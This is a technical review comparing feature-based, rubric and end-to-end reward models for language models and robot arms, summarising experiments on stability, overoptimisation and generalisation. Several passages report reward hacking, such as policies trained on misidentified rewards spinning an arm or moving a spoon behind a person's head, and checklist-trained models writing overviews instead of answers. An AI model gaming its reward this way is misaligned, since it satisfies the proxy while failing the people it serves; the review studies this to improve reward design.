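Go and colleagues used 20,000 single-turn comparisons from HH-RLHF and another 20,000 from SHP, a dataset of human-written replies to online questions. For the end-to-end baseline, they added a scalar head to Flan-T5-XL and fine-tuned it. Flan-T5-Large, a smaller model with 780 million parameters, then generated 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts. They tested the GPT-3.5 version of the CPM on at most 16 responses per prompt because of the cost. Scoring all 25,600 responses would have taken 332,800 calls to the extractor.

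The first experiment was the stability test, in which model A picked a response and model B, trained on separate data, scored the same response. The gap between their scores was much smaller for CPMs than for the end-to-end model, even when model A picked from 256 responses. In tests with 100 to 10,000 training comparisons, CPMs became stable at about 500, which fits the rough calculation above, while the end-to-end models agreed poorly with each other, especially with little data.

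This confirms that CPMs have low variance, but the test doesn't measure their other errors. Models A and B use the same features and the same extractor, so if the extractor overrates a response, it does so for both. The extractor's error and any quality the features miss cancel when we subtract one score from the other, leaving only the difference between two sets of 14 weights. Ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer for the same reason.

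### Agreement with larger reference models

In the second experiment, Go and colleagues checked the models against one outside reference reward model for each dataset. Both reference models were end-to-end models trained on larger and more varied data. The one for HH-RLHF came from OpenAssistant, the project whose reward models Revel and colleagues analysed for shortcuts. Go and colleagues used the reference model to pick the best of n responses and compared its scores with those of the models trained on 10,000 comparisons. The CPMs' scores stayed closer to the reference model's than the end-to-end baseline's did.

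Go and colleagues interpret this as evidence of better generalisation. The reference models did select better responses than the baseline in a separate test, so agreeing with them has some value. However, a reward model can also agree with a reference model because it has the same faults. The responses were unfamiliar because a different language model had written them, but the prompts came from the same datasets as the training data. The experiment therefore did not test whether either design works on new kinds of request.

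### Proxy reward against gold reward

For the overoptimisation test, Go and colleagues followed the method of Gao and colleagues. They used the reference models as gold models to generate artificial preference labels, then trained a proxy of each design on those labels. Each proxy picked the best of n responses, and the gold model scored the responses it picked.

The gap between proxy and gold scores widened with n for every design, but it was smaller for CPMs and appeared at larger n. The paper summarises this with a rank correlation. For each n, it averages the proxy scores and the gold scores of the selected responses, then measures whether the two averages rank the values of n in the same order.

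| Proxy | Largest n | HH-RLHF | SHP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPM with GPT-3.5 | 16 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| CPM with Flan-T5-XL | 256 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| End-to-end, Flan-T5-XL | 256 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

A value of 1 would mean that the gold reward rose every time the proxy did. The value of 0.057 means that stronger selection with the end-to-end proxy had almost no consistent effect on the gold reward for SHP.

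The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same language model and range of n. The GPT-3.5 version was tested under only about 1.8 nats of selection, compared with 4.5 for the others, and most proxies do well when selection is weak. Rank correlation also ignores the size of changes in reward, so a proxy could rise ten times as much as the gold reward and still have a correlation of 1.

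The experiment used end-to-end gold models, which is a weakness but probably did not favour the CPMs. If end-to-end networks tend to learn the same shortcuts, the end-to-end proxy should have had an advantage in imitating the gold models, yet the CPM followed them more closely. A more serious weakness is that the experiment applied limited optimisation pressure, using only best-of-n sampling and no reinforcement learning.

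### Did the selected responses improve?

In the final experiment, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses from Flan-T5-Large. Claude 2, which had not served as an extractor, then compared that choice with a random response from the same 16. Go and colleagues ran ten trials for each model except the GPT-3.5 version, which had one. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the selected response, with standard errors in brackets.

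| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPM with GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| CPM with Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 (0.034) | 0.580 (0.045) |
| End-to-end, Flan-T5-XL | 0.588 (0.030) | 0.564 (0.037) |
| Reference model, end-to-end with more data | 0.829 (0.050) | 0.619 (0.060) |

With the same underlying language model, the CPM won by 15 percentage points on HH-RLHF, more than three times the combined standard error. On SHP it won by less than 2 points, which is well within the error. The GPT-3.5 version did better on both. Larger Flan-T5 extractors also gave higher win rates.

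The reference model, an end-to-end model with enough data, beat the Flan-T5 CPM on HH-RLHF and did about as well as the GPT-3.5 CPM. This fits the bias-variance argument and suggests that the baseline trained on 10,000 comparisons was weak. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, trained their proxy reward models on up to 90,000.

Another test suggests that most of the CPM's advantage did not come from splitting quality into features. Go and colleagues used the Flan-T5 score for helpfulness alone, which amounts to one overall judgement. It won 70.7% of the time, against 74.2% for all 14 features and 75.4% for the best six. This single score therefore accounted for about three quarters of the 14-feature model's lead over the end-to-end model, and the remaining 3.5 points are within the error. They suggest that the preference dataset was too small to train the standard model well, while a prompted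 model could draw on its general training. Yang and colleagues later argued that a new scalar head can damage what the network learned in pretraining, so part of the benefit may also come from leaving the network unchanged.

The judging set-up may also have helped the CPMs. Claude's prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as the criteria to rate, and all four are on the CPM's feature list. The task was also easy in places because Flan-T5-Large sometimes answered with a single word, such as "Robots" or "angel", so a reward model could win many comparisons just by choosing full sentences. A stronger language model makes fewer obvious mistakes and more plausible ones, which are harder for an extractor to detect.

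Paraphrasing all 13 of the CPM's questions made no statistically significant difference to the Flan-T5 version's win rate, which was 71.7% with the new wording.

### Later tests with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the whole comparison with current models, but several have repeated parts of it.

The closest study is *Dataset Featurization*, by Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025). They mainly wanted to discover features automatically and used the original 14 as a baseline. With GPT-4 as the extractor, those 14 features predicted 68.9% of human choices on HH-RLHF and 65.9% on SHP. Best-of-n selection won 81% and 56.2% of comparisons, respectively, with GPT-4 Turbo judging responses still written by Flan-T5-Large. They did not train an end-to-end baseline or run a proxy-against-gold test.

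The stability results of Bravansky and colleagues weaken the claim that a model with so few weights cannot fit noise. Two models trained on separate data diverged only at high n on HH-RLHF, but they diverged clearly from about n = 4 on SHP. The most stable SHP model used five discovered features, and the researchers think larger sets overfitted to noisy preferences. But this model was the least accurate, at 61.9%, compared with 67.9% for one with 50 features.

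A regression on a few features can predict human preferences almost as accurately as a large network. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) fitted a logistic regression to 23 features that a language model had labelled, such as which of two responses was more truthful. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, while an end-to-end preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. The regression's features compare two responses, so it would need changes before it could score a single response as a reward.

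The most informative recent experiment concerns biased labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 scored criteria and used the 89 that varied enough in their data or were needed for their experiments. Unlike most rubrics, this list stays the same for every prompt, so it works like a much longer CPM. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored responses on the criteria and also ranked them according to the full constitution. The researchers then fitted linear weights to predict the rankings from the scores.

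They then added gender bias to the labels for a task in which a model recommends one of two jobs, one mostly held by women and the other by men. They flipped preferences that went against the stereotype, with a probability that they raised from 0 to 1. They trained the feature-based model and five end-to-end reward models on these labels, used each to select responses, and fine-tuned language models on the selected responses. As the labels became more biased, stereotyped recommendations rose substantially with end-to-end rewards but hardly changed with feature-based ones. The same pattern appeared when the fine-tuned models recommended films, a task that was not in the training data.

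The feature list explains the result. One criterion measures whether advice changes with a person's demographic characteristics, but none records which group benefits. The weights therefore cannot directly encode a preference for stereotypes, a limitation the developer wants in this case. Some bias could still get through if other features happen to correlate with stereotyped advice.

However, the two designs used different training data. The end-to-end models trained on 400 job comparisons, all subject to the flipping. The feature-based model was fitted to 200 of those comparisons and about 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks, which would have diluted the bias. A fairer test would train both designs on the same mixture.

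Fitted weights can reward a bias even when it is on the feature list. The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. Gaebler and colleagues could see the positive weight and replace it with a penalty. The language models they trained after this change were less swayed by whether a user claimed to like or dislike a piece of writing, including on types of text left out of training.

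This study applied little optimisation pressure. The reward model chose from two to nine prepared responses per prompt, and the language model then learned to imitate the chosen responses. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether stronger optimisation, with the language model generating new responses as it learns, would lead to reward hacking.

OpenAI has used fitted feature weights in reinforcement learning, but only for part of the reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) breaks a safety policy into true-or-false statements, such as "the refusal contains judgemental language", and uses a language model to grade each one. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the safety reward is a weighted sum of these grades, with weights fitted so that better responses outscore worse ones by a margin. OpenAI added this to the score from a conventional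 reward model trained only for helpfulness and optimised the total with PPO. The result therefore cannot show how a purely feature-based reward would behave.

Other recent work supports the finding that prompted models need little preference data. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that criteria learned from as few as 70 examples can match or beat fully trained reward models. In *CDRRM*, Liu and Yan (2026) trained a model to write criteria from 3,000 examples. An unmodified language model using those criteria outperformed fully fine-tuned baselines. Like the single helpfulness question, both methods rely on what the judging model has already learned.

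But end-to-end models can now be trained on far more than 10,000 comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of their Skywork model on 40 million pairs. It averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 86.0 for the combined verdicts of the language models that had helped to label its data. The language models did better on the two benchmarks that focus on objectively correct answers, while the trained reward model did better on most of the others, which mainly involve more subjective preferences. Because the language models gave overall verdicts, this comparison did not test named features.

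## Teaching features before rewards in robot learning

Go and colleagues had to check their reward models against other models, because nobody can write down the true reward for a chatbot's reply. In a robotics experiment, researchers can choose the true reward, such as a penalty for holding a cup above a laptop, and then measure how far a learned reward is from it. Roboticists had also compared feature-based and end-to-end reward models before Go and colleagues did, using features that people taught directly to a robot arm.

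### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three algorithms for this and described a basic difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good.

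Early methods narrowed the choice by assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as

R(s) = w · φ(s)

where s is the state (the current situation of the robot and its surroundings), φ(s) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. In their driving simulator, 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane.

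Their algorithm adds up each feature over the demonstrations, counting later moments less, and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with nearly the same totals. If the totals match, the policy earns as much reward as the expert does, whatever weight the true reward gives each feature. The number of demonstrations their proof requires grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

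In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, two minutes of demonstration was enough to imitate each of five driving styles. The fitted weight on collisions was −0.077 for a careful driver and +0.234 for one who tried to hit other cars. These weights make sense, but Abbeel and Ng warned that their theory guarantees only the policy's performance, not the weights.

Someone still had to list the features in advance. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) used a neural network for the reward and extended the method to raw inputs, making it end-to-end. Maximum entropy methods assume that a person chooses a trajectory, or sequence of states, with probability proportional to eᴿ, where R is its total reward. With only two trajectories to choose from, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

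### One demonstration, many rewards

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop to avoid spilling liquid on it. The robot could conclude that the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop. But the cup also stayed upright and followed a curved path, so a reward for either would explain the demonstration just as well.

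More demonstrations help only if they distinguish between these explanations. Ten more trips around the laptop with an upright cup would fit the first two equally well, while a trip with a tilted, empty cup would count against the second. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even perfect knowledge of the optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. For a common class of problems, they showed that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

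A more flexible reward model needs more of this variety. The end-to-end network that Bobu and colleagues used for comparison took in 27 coordinates and had two layers of 128 units. That gave it roughly 20,000 weights, while a weighted sum of three known features has only three. The network had to learn which aspects of the scene mattered, and how much, from the same few demonstrations.

### Feature traces

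*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, FERL, that splits reward learning into two steps. A person first teaches each feature separately, using a new kind of input called a feature trace, which is a sequence of states along which the feature's value steadily falls. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person puts the robot's gripper directly above the laptop and drags the gripper away until the distance seems safe.

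The method then works as follows:

1. The person gives several traces, starting at different heights and moving in different directions.
2. A program turns each trace into pairs of states. In each pair, the earlier state should have the higher feature value. A trace of 31 states, the average length, gives 465 pairs.
3. The program also pairs the starts of different traces with each other, and likewise the ends. The two states in each of these pairs should have equal values.
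4. A small neural network learns a feature value φ for every state. It predicts that state s has a higher value than state s′ with probability σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)). The target is 1 for ordered pairs and 0.5 for equal ones.
5. The robot learns a weight for each feature from a few demonstrations or corrections.

Step 4 uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compare states on one property, whereas an end-to-end reward model compares whole responses on all properties at once. Ten traces of average length give 4,650 pairs of states in which one ranks above the other and 90 in which they rank equally, though neighbouring states give overlapping information.

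Feature traces also cover states that good demonstrations leave out. For example, a trace starts with the cup over the laptop. A careful person never carries the cup there, so an end-to-end model has no direct evidence about how bad that would be.

### Results with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a robot arm with seven joints. In the online setting, the robot started with two features, and a person pushed the arm to correct it for ignoring a third, which was closeness to a laptop, closeness to a person or height above the table. If the two known features explained the push poorly, the robot prompted the person for traces of a new one.

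The baseline was an end-to-end network that learned from demonstrations and also received the two known features. Its demonstrations contained about twice as many states as FERL's traces. The researchers gave each method one to ten traces or demonstrations, then compared each learned reward with the true reward at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach.

FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. Its error fell steadily with more traces, while the baseline's showed no consistent trend. The reported test statistics imply that the choice of method explained about 36% of the variation in error left after accounting for the task and the amount of data.

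The movements differed much less. Bobu and colleagues planned paths between 100 pairs of start and goal positions and scored the paths with the true reward. FERL's paths were better on average, but the choice of method explained only about 2% of the remaining variation. A robot can apparently move fairly well with an inaccurate reward if the errors lie away from the paths it considers. These figures come from only one set of ten traces or demonstrations per task.

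In the offline setting, the robot started with no features. FERL received up to ten traces and one demonstration per feature, while the baseline received up to ten demonstrations per feature. For the task with three features, this meant about 1,100 states for FERL and 1,900 for the baseline. FERL's reward was again more accurate overall. But when the true reward depended only on height above the table, the baseline eventually learned it well and produced equally good movements. Movement quality did not differ significantly across all three tasks, but it did when the researchers left out the one-feature task.

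Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught the three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. The resulting features were much closer to expert quality than to random. FERL with these features still beat the baseline in the online setting, where only one feature was missing, but had no reliable advantage in the offline setting, where all three features came from novices. The test favoured the baseline, which had expert demonstrations from the real robot in both settings. Even so, the offline result shows that a feature-based reward can lose its advantage when several of its feature scores are noisy, even if experts supply the data for combining them.

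### What the comparison leaves open

FERL and the baseline differed in their data as well as their design. FERL's traces identified which property mattered and included states that the demonstrations avoided. The experiments therefore show that teaching features uses human effort efficiently, but not that a feature bottleneck by itself makes a reward generalise better. The true reward was also always a weighted sum of features that the robot already had or a person taught it, so the experiments never tested FERL with a feature missing.

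Learning a single feature can also run into the identifiability problem. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train feature networks on both positions and orientations, because the networks relied on accidental correlations between the two, so they had to train on one or the other.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, studied a harder case, in which an irrelevant cup stood beside the laptop. Dragging the arm away from the laptop also moved the arm away from the cup, so none of the four models they tested, including FERL, could identify from these traces which object mattered. All four learned to avoid the original positions of both. The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. One of their models, which described each object by its position relative to the gripper, now learned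 a feature close to the true one. FERL still could not, and the other two avoided too wide an area. The researchers generated all the traces themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would teach this way.

### Accurate predictions and poor behaviour

The end-to-end rewards in these experiments were learned from little data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used far more in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In each of several simulated tasks, they generated 324 trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy, then used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs without error. They trained a neural network reward model on these preferences and used reinforcement learning to optimise a policy for the learned reward.

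In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for each policy |
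| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column rules out poor optimisation as the explanation. In every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score.

The Feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Its network rewarded a lower signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's. Almost all the training trajectories approached from the front, where moving the spoon closer to the mouth also lowers the signed difference. For example, if the mouth is at 0 and the spoon starts at 10, moving the spoon to 0 reduces both the distance and the signed difference. Moving it on to −10 increases the distance but lowers the signed difference further, so it increases the network's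 reward.

In Reacher, 8 of the 13 input numbers were distractors that had no effect on the true reward, including the joint angles and joint speeds. High speed happened to go with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Removing the distractors greatly improved performance. Doing so did not help in Feeding, because the true reward depended on the spoon's position relative to the mouth and the network had learned the wrong function of that position. A weighted sum of the same inputs would have the same problem, since it cannot turn a signed difference into a distance, so a feature-based reward needs the distance itself as a feature.

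More data raised success in Feeding from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with the full set, but it hardly helped in Itch Scratching, where neither a larger network nor removing distractors solved the problem. Performance there improved dramatically when Tien and colleagues added an input recording whether the robot had just made a successful scratching motion. The network already had the positions and forces needed to work this out, but had not learned to combine them. This is probably the study's best evidence for named features, although the simulator computed this one without error.

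Leaving out an important input was just as damaging. In another Feeding test, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model received no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food.

Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict any of this. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. A larger network matched the true reward more closely on the training trajectories but less closely on the states that the optimised policy visited. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust, but theirs were pretrained language models, while these were small networks trained from scratch.

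In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, however, the learned reward was roughly aligned with the true one given at least 7,140 pairs. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. The end-to-end baseline in the FERL study also did well when only one simple property mattered.

### From robots to language models

Language models can now supply some of the guidance that people gave through feature traces. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and asked which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. Training then penalised the reward network for changing its output when the other numbers changed. This method performed up to 15% better than earlier language-guided methods and needed up to 4.7 times less data. Its reward is still a single network, so identifying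 the relevant features can help an end-to-end model too. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to preferences by collecting people's reasons along with their choices.

Language models show the same gap between held-out accuracy and behaviour under optimisation. Feature traces could plausibly be adapted to text too. For example, a developer could rewrite a medical answer several times, making the dose less accurate each time while keeping the length and tone fixed. This would isolate one property more cleanly than ordinary preference pairs usually do.

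FERL's numerical advantage is much less likely to transfer to text. The robot's state had 27 coordinates, and 10,000 test positions could cover the arm's whole reach, while no sample comes close to covering the possible responses to a prompt. Bobu and colleagues had not extended the method even to images. They also expected people to struggle to teach an abstract feature such as comfort, and many features that matter in text, such as helpfulness, are at least as abstract.

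The source of the feature scores also matters. A person showed the robot what closeness to a laptop meant, and the researchers could check what it learned against a formula. A language model's factuality score usually comes from a prompted grader, and there is no formula for checking it.

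## Rubrics as rewards, compared with scalar reward models

Rubrics make a grader's job easier by replacing a general question, such as whether a response is factual, with questions specific to the prompt. They are now the most common form of feature-based reward in language-model training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes their use alongside automatic checks, as in mathematics, and for tasks that have no such check.

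### How a rubric becomes a reward

Before training, an expert or a language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight *w*. During training, a grader reads a response and returns a verdict *c* for each criterion, 1 for met and 0 for not met. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

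Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a medical example. A girl has repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye and has used decongestants for a long time. She now has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc, and the prompt asks for the likely diagnosis. The answer is cavernous sinus thrombosis, an infected blood clot behind the eyes. These are the verdicts on two responses, both from Gemini 2.5 Pro:

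| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the correct diagnosis | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| States that it is an emergency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Links the eye pain and decongestants to sinusitis | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the double vision | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the swollen optic disc | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the chills | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Includes a disclaimer or advice to seek care | 2 | 0 | 0 |
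| Mentions orbital cellulitis as an alternative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions high-dose intravenous antibiotics | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Points earned | 20 | 18 | 18 |

Both responses receive 18/20, or 0.9, so training does not favour either. Ties are a known weakness of yes-or-no verdicts. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had one small commercial model write rubrics and another grade each response separately. This method averaged 42.1% over ten benchmark categories, against 64.9% for a direct verdict with no rubric and 71.3% when the grader applied the rubric to both responses side by side. Their system avoids many ties by using the grader's probabilities of "true" and "false" instead of its verdicts.

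Go and colleagues fitted the weights of their 14 fixed features to human choices. With a rubric, whoever writes the criteria usually sets the weights too. GPT-4.1 assigned the weights in the table on a scale from 1 to 3, without any human preference data.

A rubric written for a single prompt supplies knowledge the grader would otherwise need. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the whole deficit at once is risky. A grader scoring general factual accuracy would need this medical knowledge. The rubric states the figure of 150, so the grader only has to check the response for it.

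A wrong figure in a rubric would reward wrong answers. The medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues has more than 150,000 criteria for about 20,000 prompts, so checking them all would take far more work than reading the 14 weights of a compositional preference model.

The exact weights may matter less than which criteria a rubric includes. In one test by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained without importance labels on the criteria scored 38.8% on medical questions, compared with 37.2% for a model trained with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Developers can also fit rubric weights to data. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) does this with preference pairs and a shared bank of criteria.

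### Rubrics against an overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. In the baselines, it gave each response an overall rating from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer. These baselines are prompted judges, so the experiment tests whether a rubric improves a judge. It gives no direct evidence about scalar reward models trained on preferences.

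The best rubric method beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%. In this method, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, rather than using the weighted sum. Training with the weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but by less.

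A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The bottom row of the table compares rubrics that a language model wrote with and without seeing the reference answer.

| Reward during training | No reference answer | With reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
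| Overall rating guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without reference answers and 4.2 points with them. Physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, about the same as with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four equally weighted criteria for every prompt, covering correctness, completeness, concision and practical help. These did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from specific criteria. However, four equally weighted criteria are a weaker baseline than 14 features with fitted weights.

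The HealthBench results probably overstate the benefit of rubric rewards. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, so the training resembled the test. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both, so any habit the model learned because the grader overrated it could also raise the test score. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids these problems, and the gain there was much smaller.

### Checklists against scalar reward models

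Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists directly with trained reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They collected 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had small models write answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed the ways the answers could fail and turned these into weighted yes-or-no questions.

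The same 72-billion-parameter model graded the responses. Although the questions were yes-or-no, it scored each one from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 attempts. Language models are bad at tasks like counting letters, so for such requirements the model also wrote a small program to check the response. The researchers gave the program's result and the model's own score equal weight.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses, two for each instruction. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The baselines used the same method but chose the better response differently. One used Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model that ranked fourth on RewardBench at the time. Another used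 ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that combines several rewards. A third used overall scores that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave without a checklist.

IFEval tests formatting instructions that a program can check, and InFoBench and FollowBench test more varied constraints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a model beats a reference model on general requests. All figures are percentages.

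| Source of preferences | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, 27B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

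Checklists came first on the three tests of detailed instructions, though on IFEval they only avoided the losses the other methods caused. Skywork did better on both tests of general requests, leading by more than four points on AlpacaEval. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for following explicit instructions but not for general conversation. A checklist drawn from an instruction covers what the user spelled out, while a model trained on preferences may have learned qualities that people like but don't ask for.

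The methods in the last two rows use the same grader, and the checklist improved results on every benchmark. The checking programs account for only part of the improvement. Without them, the checklist method still scored 73.8% on FollowBench, compared with 70.3% for the judge with no checklist.

The comparison with Skywork is much less controlled, because the two graders differed in size (72 billion parameters for the checklist grader and 27 billion for Skywork), model family and training data. Skywork ranked the fixed pairs in RewardBench much more accurately, scoring 89.9% against 80.7% on difficult chat questions and 93.0% against 71.4% on safety. Yet training on its preferences made the language model worse at IFEval and FollowBench, so accuracy on fixed pairs was again a poor guide to the result of training.

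Viswanathan and colleagues saw signs of reward hacking in their first experiments. Models trained to satisfy checklists sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Rubrics written from the prompt alone often fail to separate good responses from excellent ones, as in the tied example. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model most needs to be accurate among these high-quality responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β ideally multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the proxy reward, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If β is 0.1, the multiplier for a response with a reward of 1 is e⁵, or about 148, times as large as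 for a response with a reward of 0.5. Errors at high rewards therefore affect the result far more than errors at low rewards.

Suppose that both rewards are ranks from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the gold rank of a response whose proxy rank is u. The average gold rank after training is

∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

This is also the trained model's win rate against the original model. The KL divergence depends only on β, since the proxy reorders the same ranks. The table applies the formula to a proxy that ranks the worse half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the better half.

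| β | KL divergence, in nats | Win rate, perfect proxy | Win rate, better half reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99% | 51% |

The last column rises and then falls, like the overoptimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured. If the proxy reverses the worse half instead, the win rate at β = 0.1 is still about 90%.

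The derivation assumes that the proxy reward depends only on the gold reward, so two equally good responses always receive the same score. A reward model that favours long answers breaks this assumption. The result therefore shows where errors do the most damage, but not how a language model finds them.

To score the best responses more accurately, Zhang and colleagues show the rubric writer the two highest-scoring responses and ask it for criteria that distinguish them. For the medical question, GPT-4.1 added a requirement for urgent imaging, among other changes. The new rubric has 12 criteria worth 27 points in total. Response 1 earns 25 points and response 2 earns 22, which breaks the tie.

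The grading in this example looks too generous. Response 1 receives credit for linking the eye pain to an infection and for noting that other nerves may be affected, but neither statement appears in its printed text, which may be abridged. Changing both verdicts to 0 would reduce its score to 21 and reverse the ranking, so a finer rubric is useful only if the grader applies it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also trained scalar reward models for comparison, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses to 5,000 medical prompts. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using either the scalar or the rubric reward. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the trained models' responses against those of Qwen3-8B, while GPT-4.1-mini graded responses on the rubric criteria during training.

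| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar model, pairs written by Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Scalar model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs added | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong responses | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric refined with four strong, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone did worse than both scalar models, and only the most refined rubrics clearly did better. Those rubrics drew on responses from 16 leading models, information the scalar models did not have. The scalar models also trained for ten passes over their data instead of the usual one, so overfitting may have weakened them.

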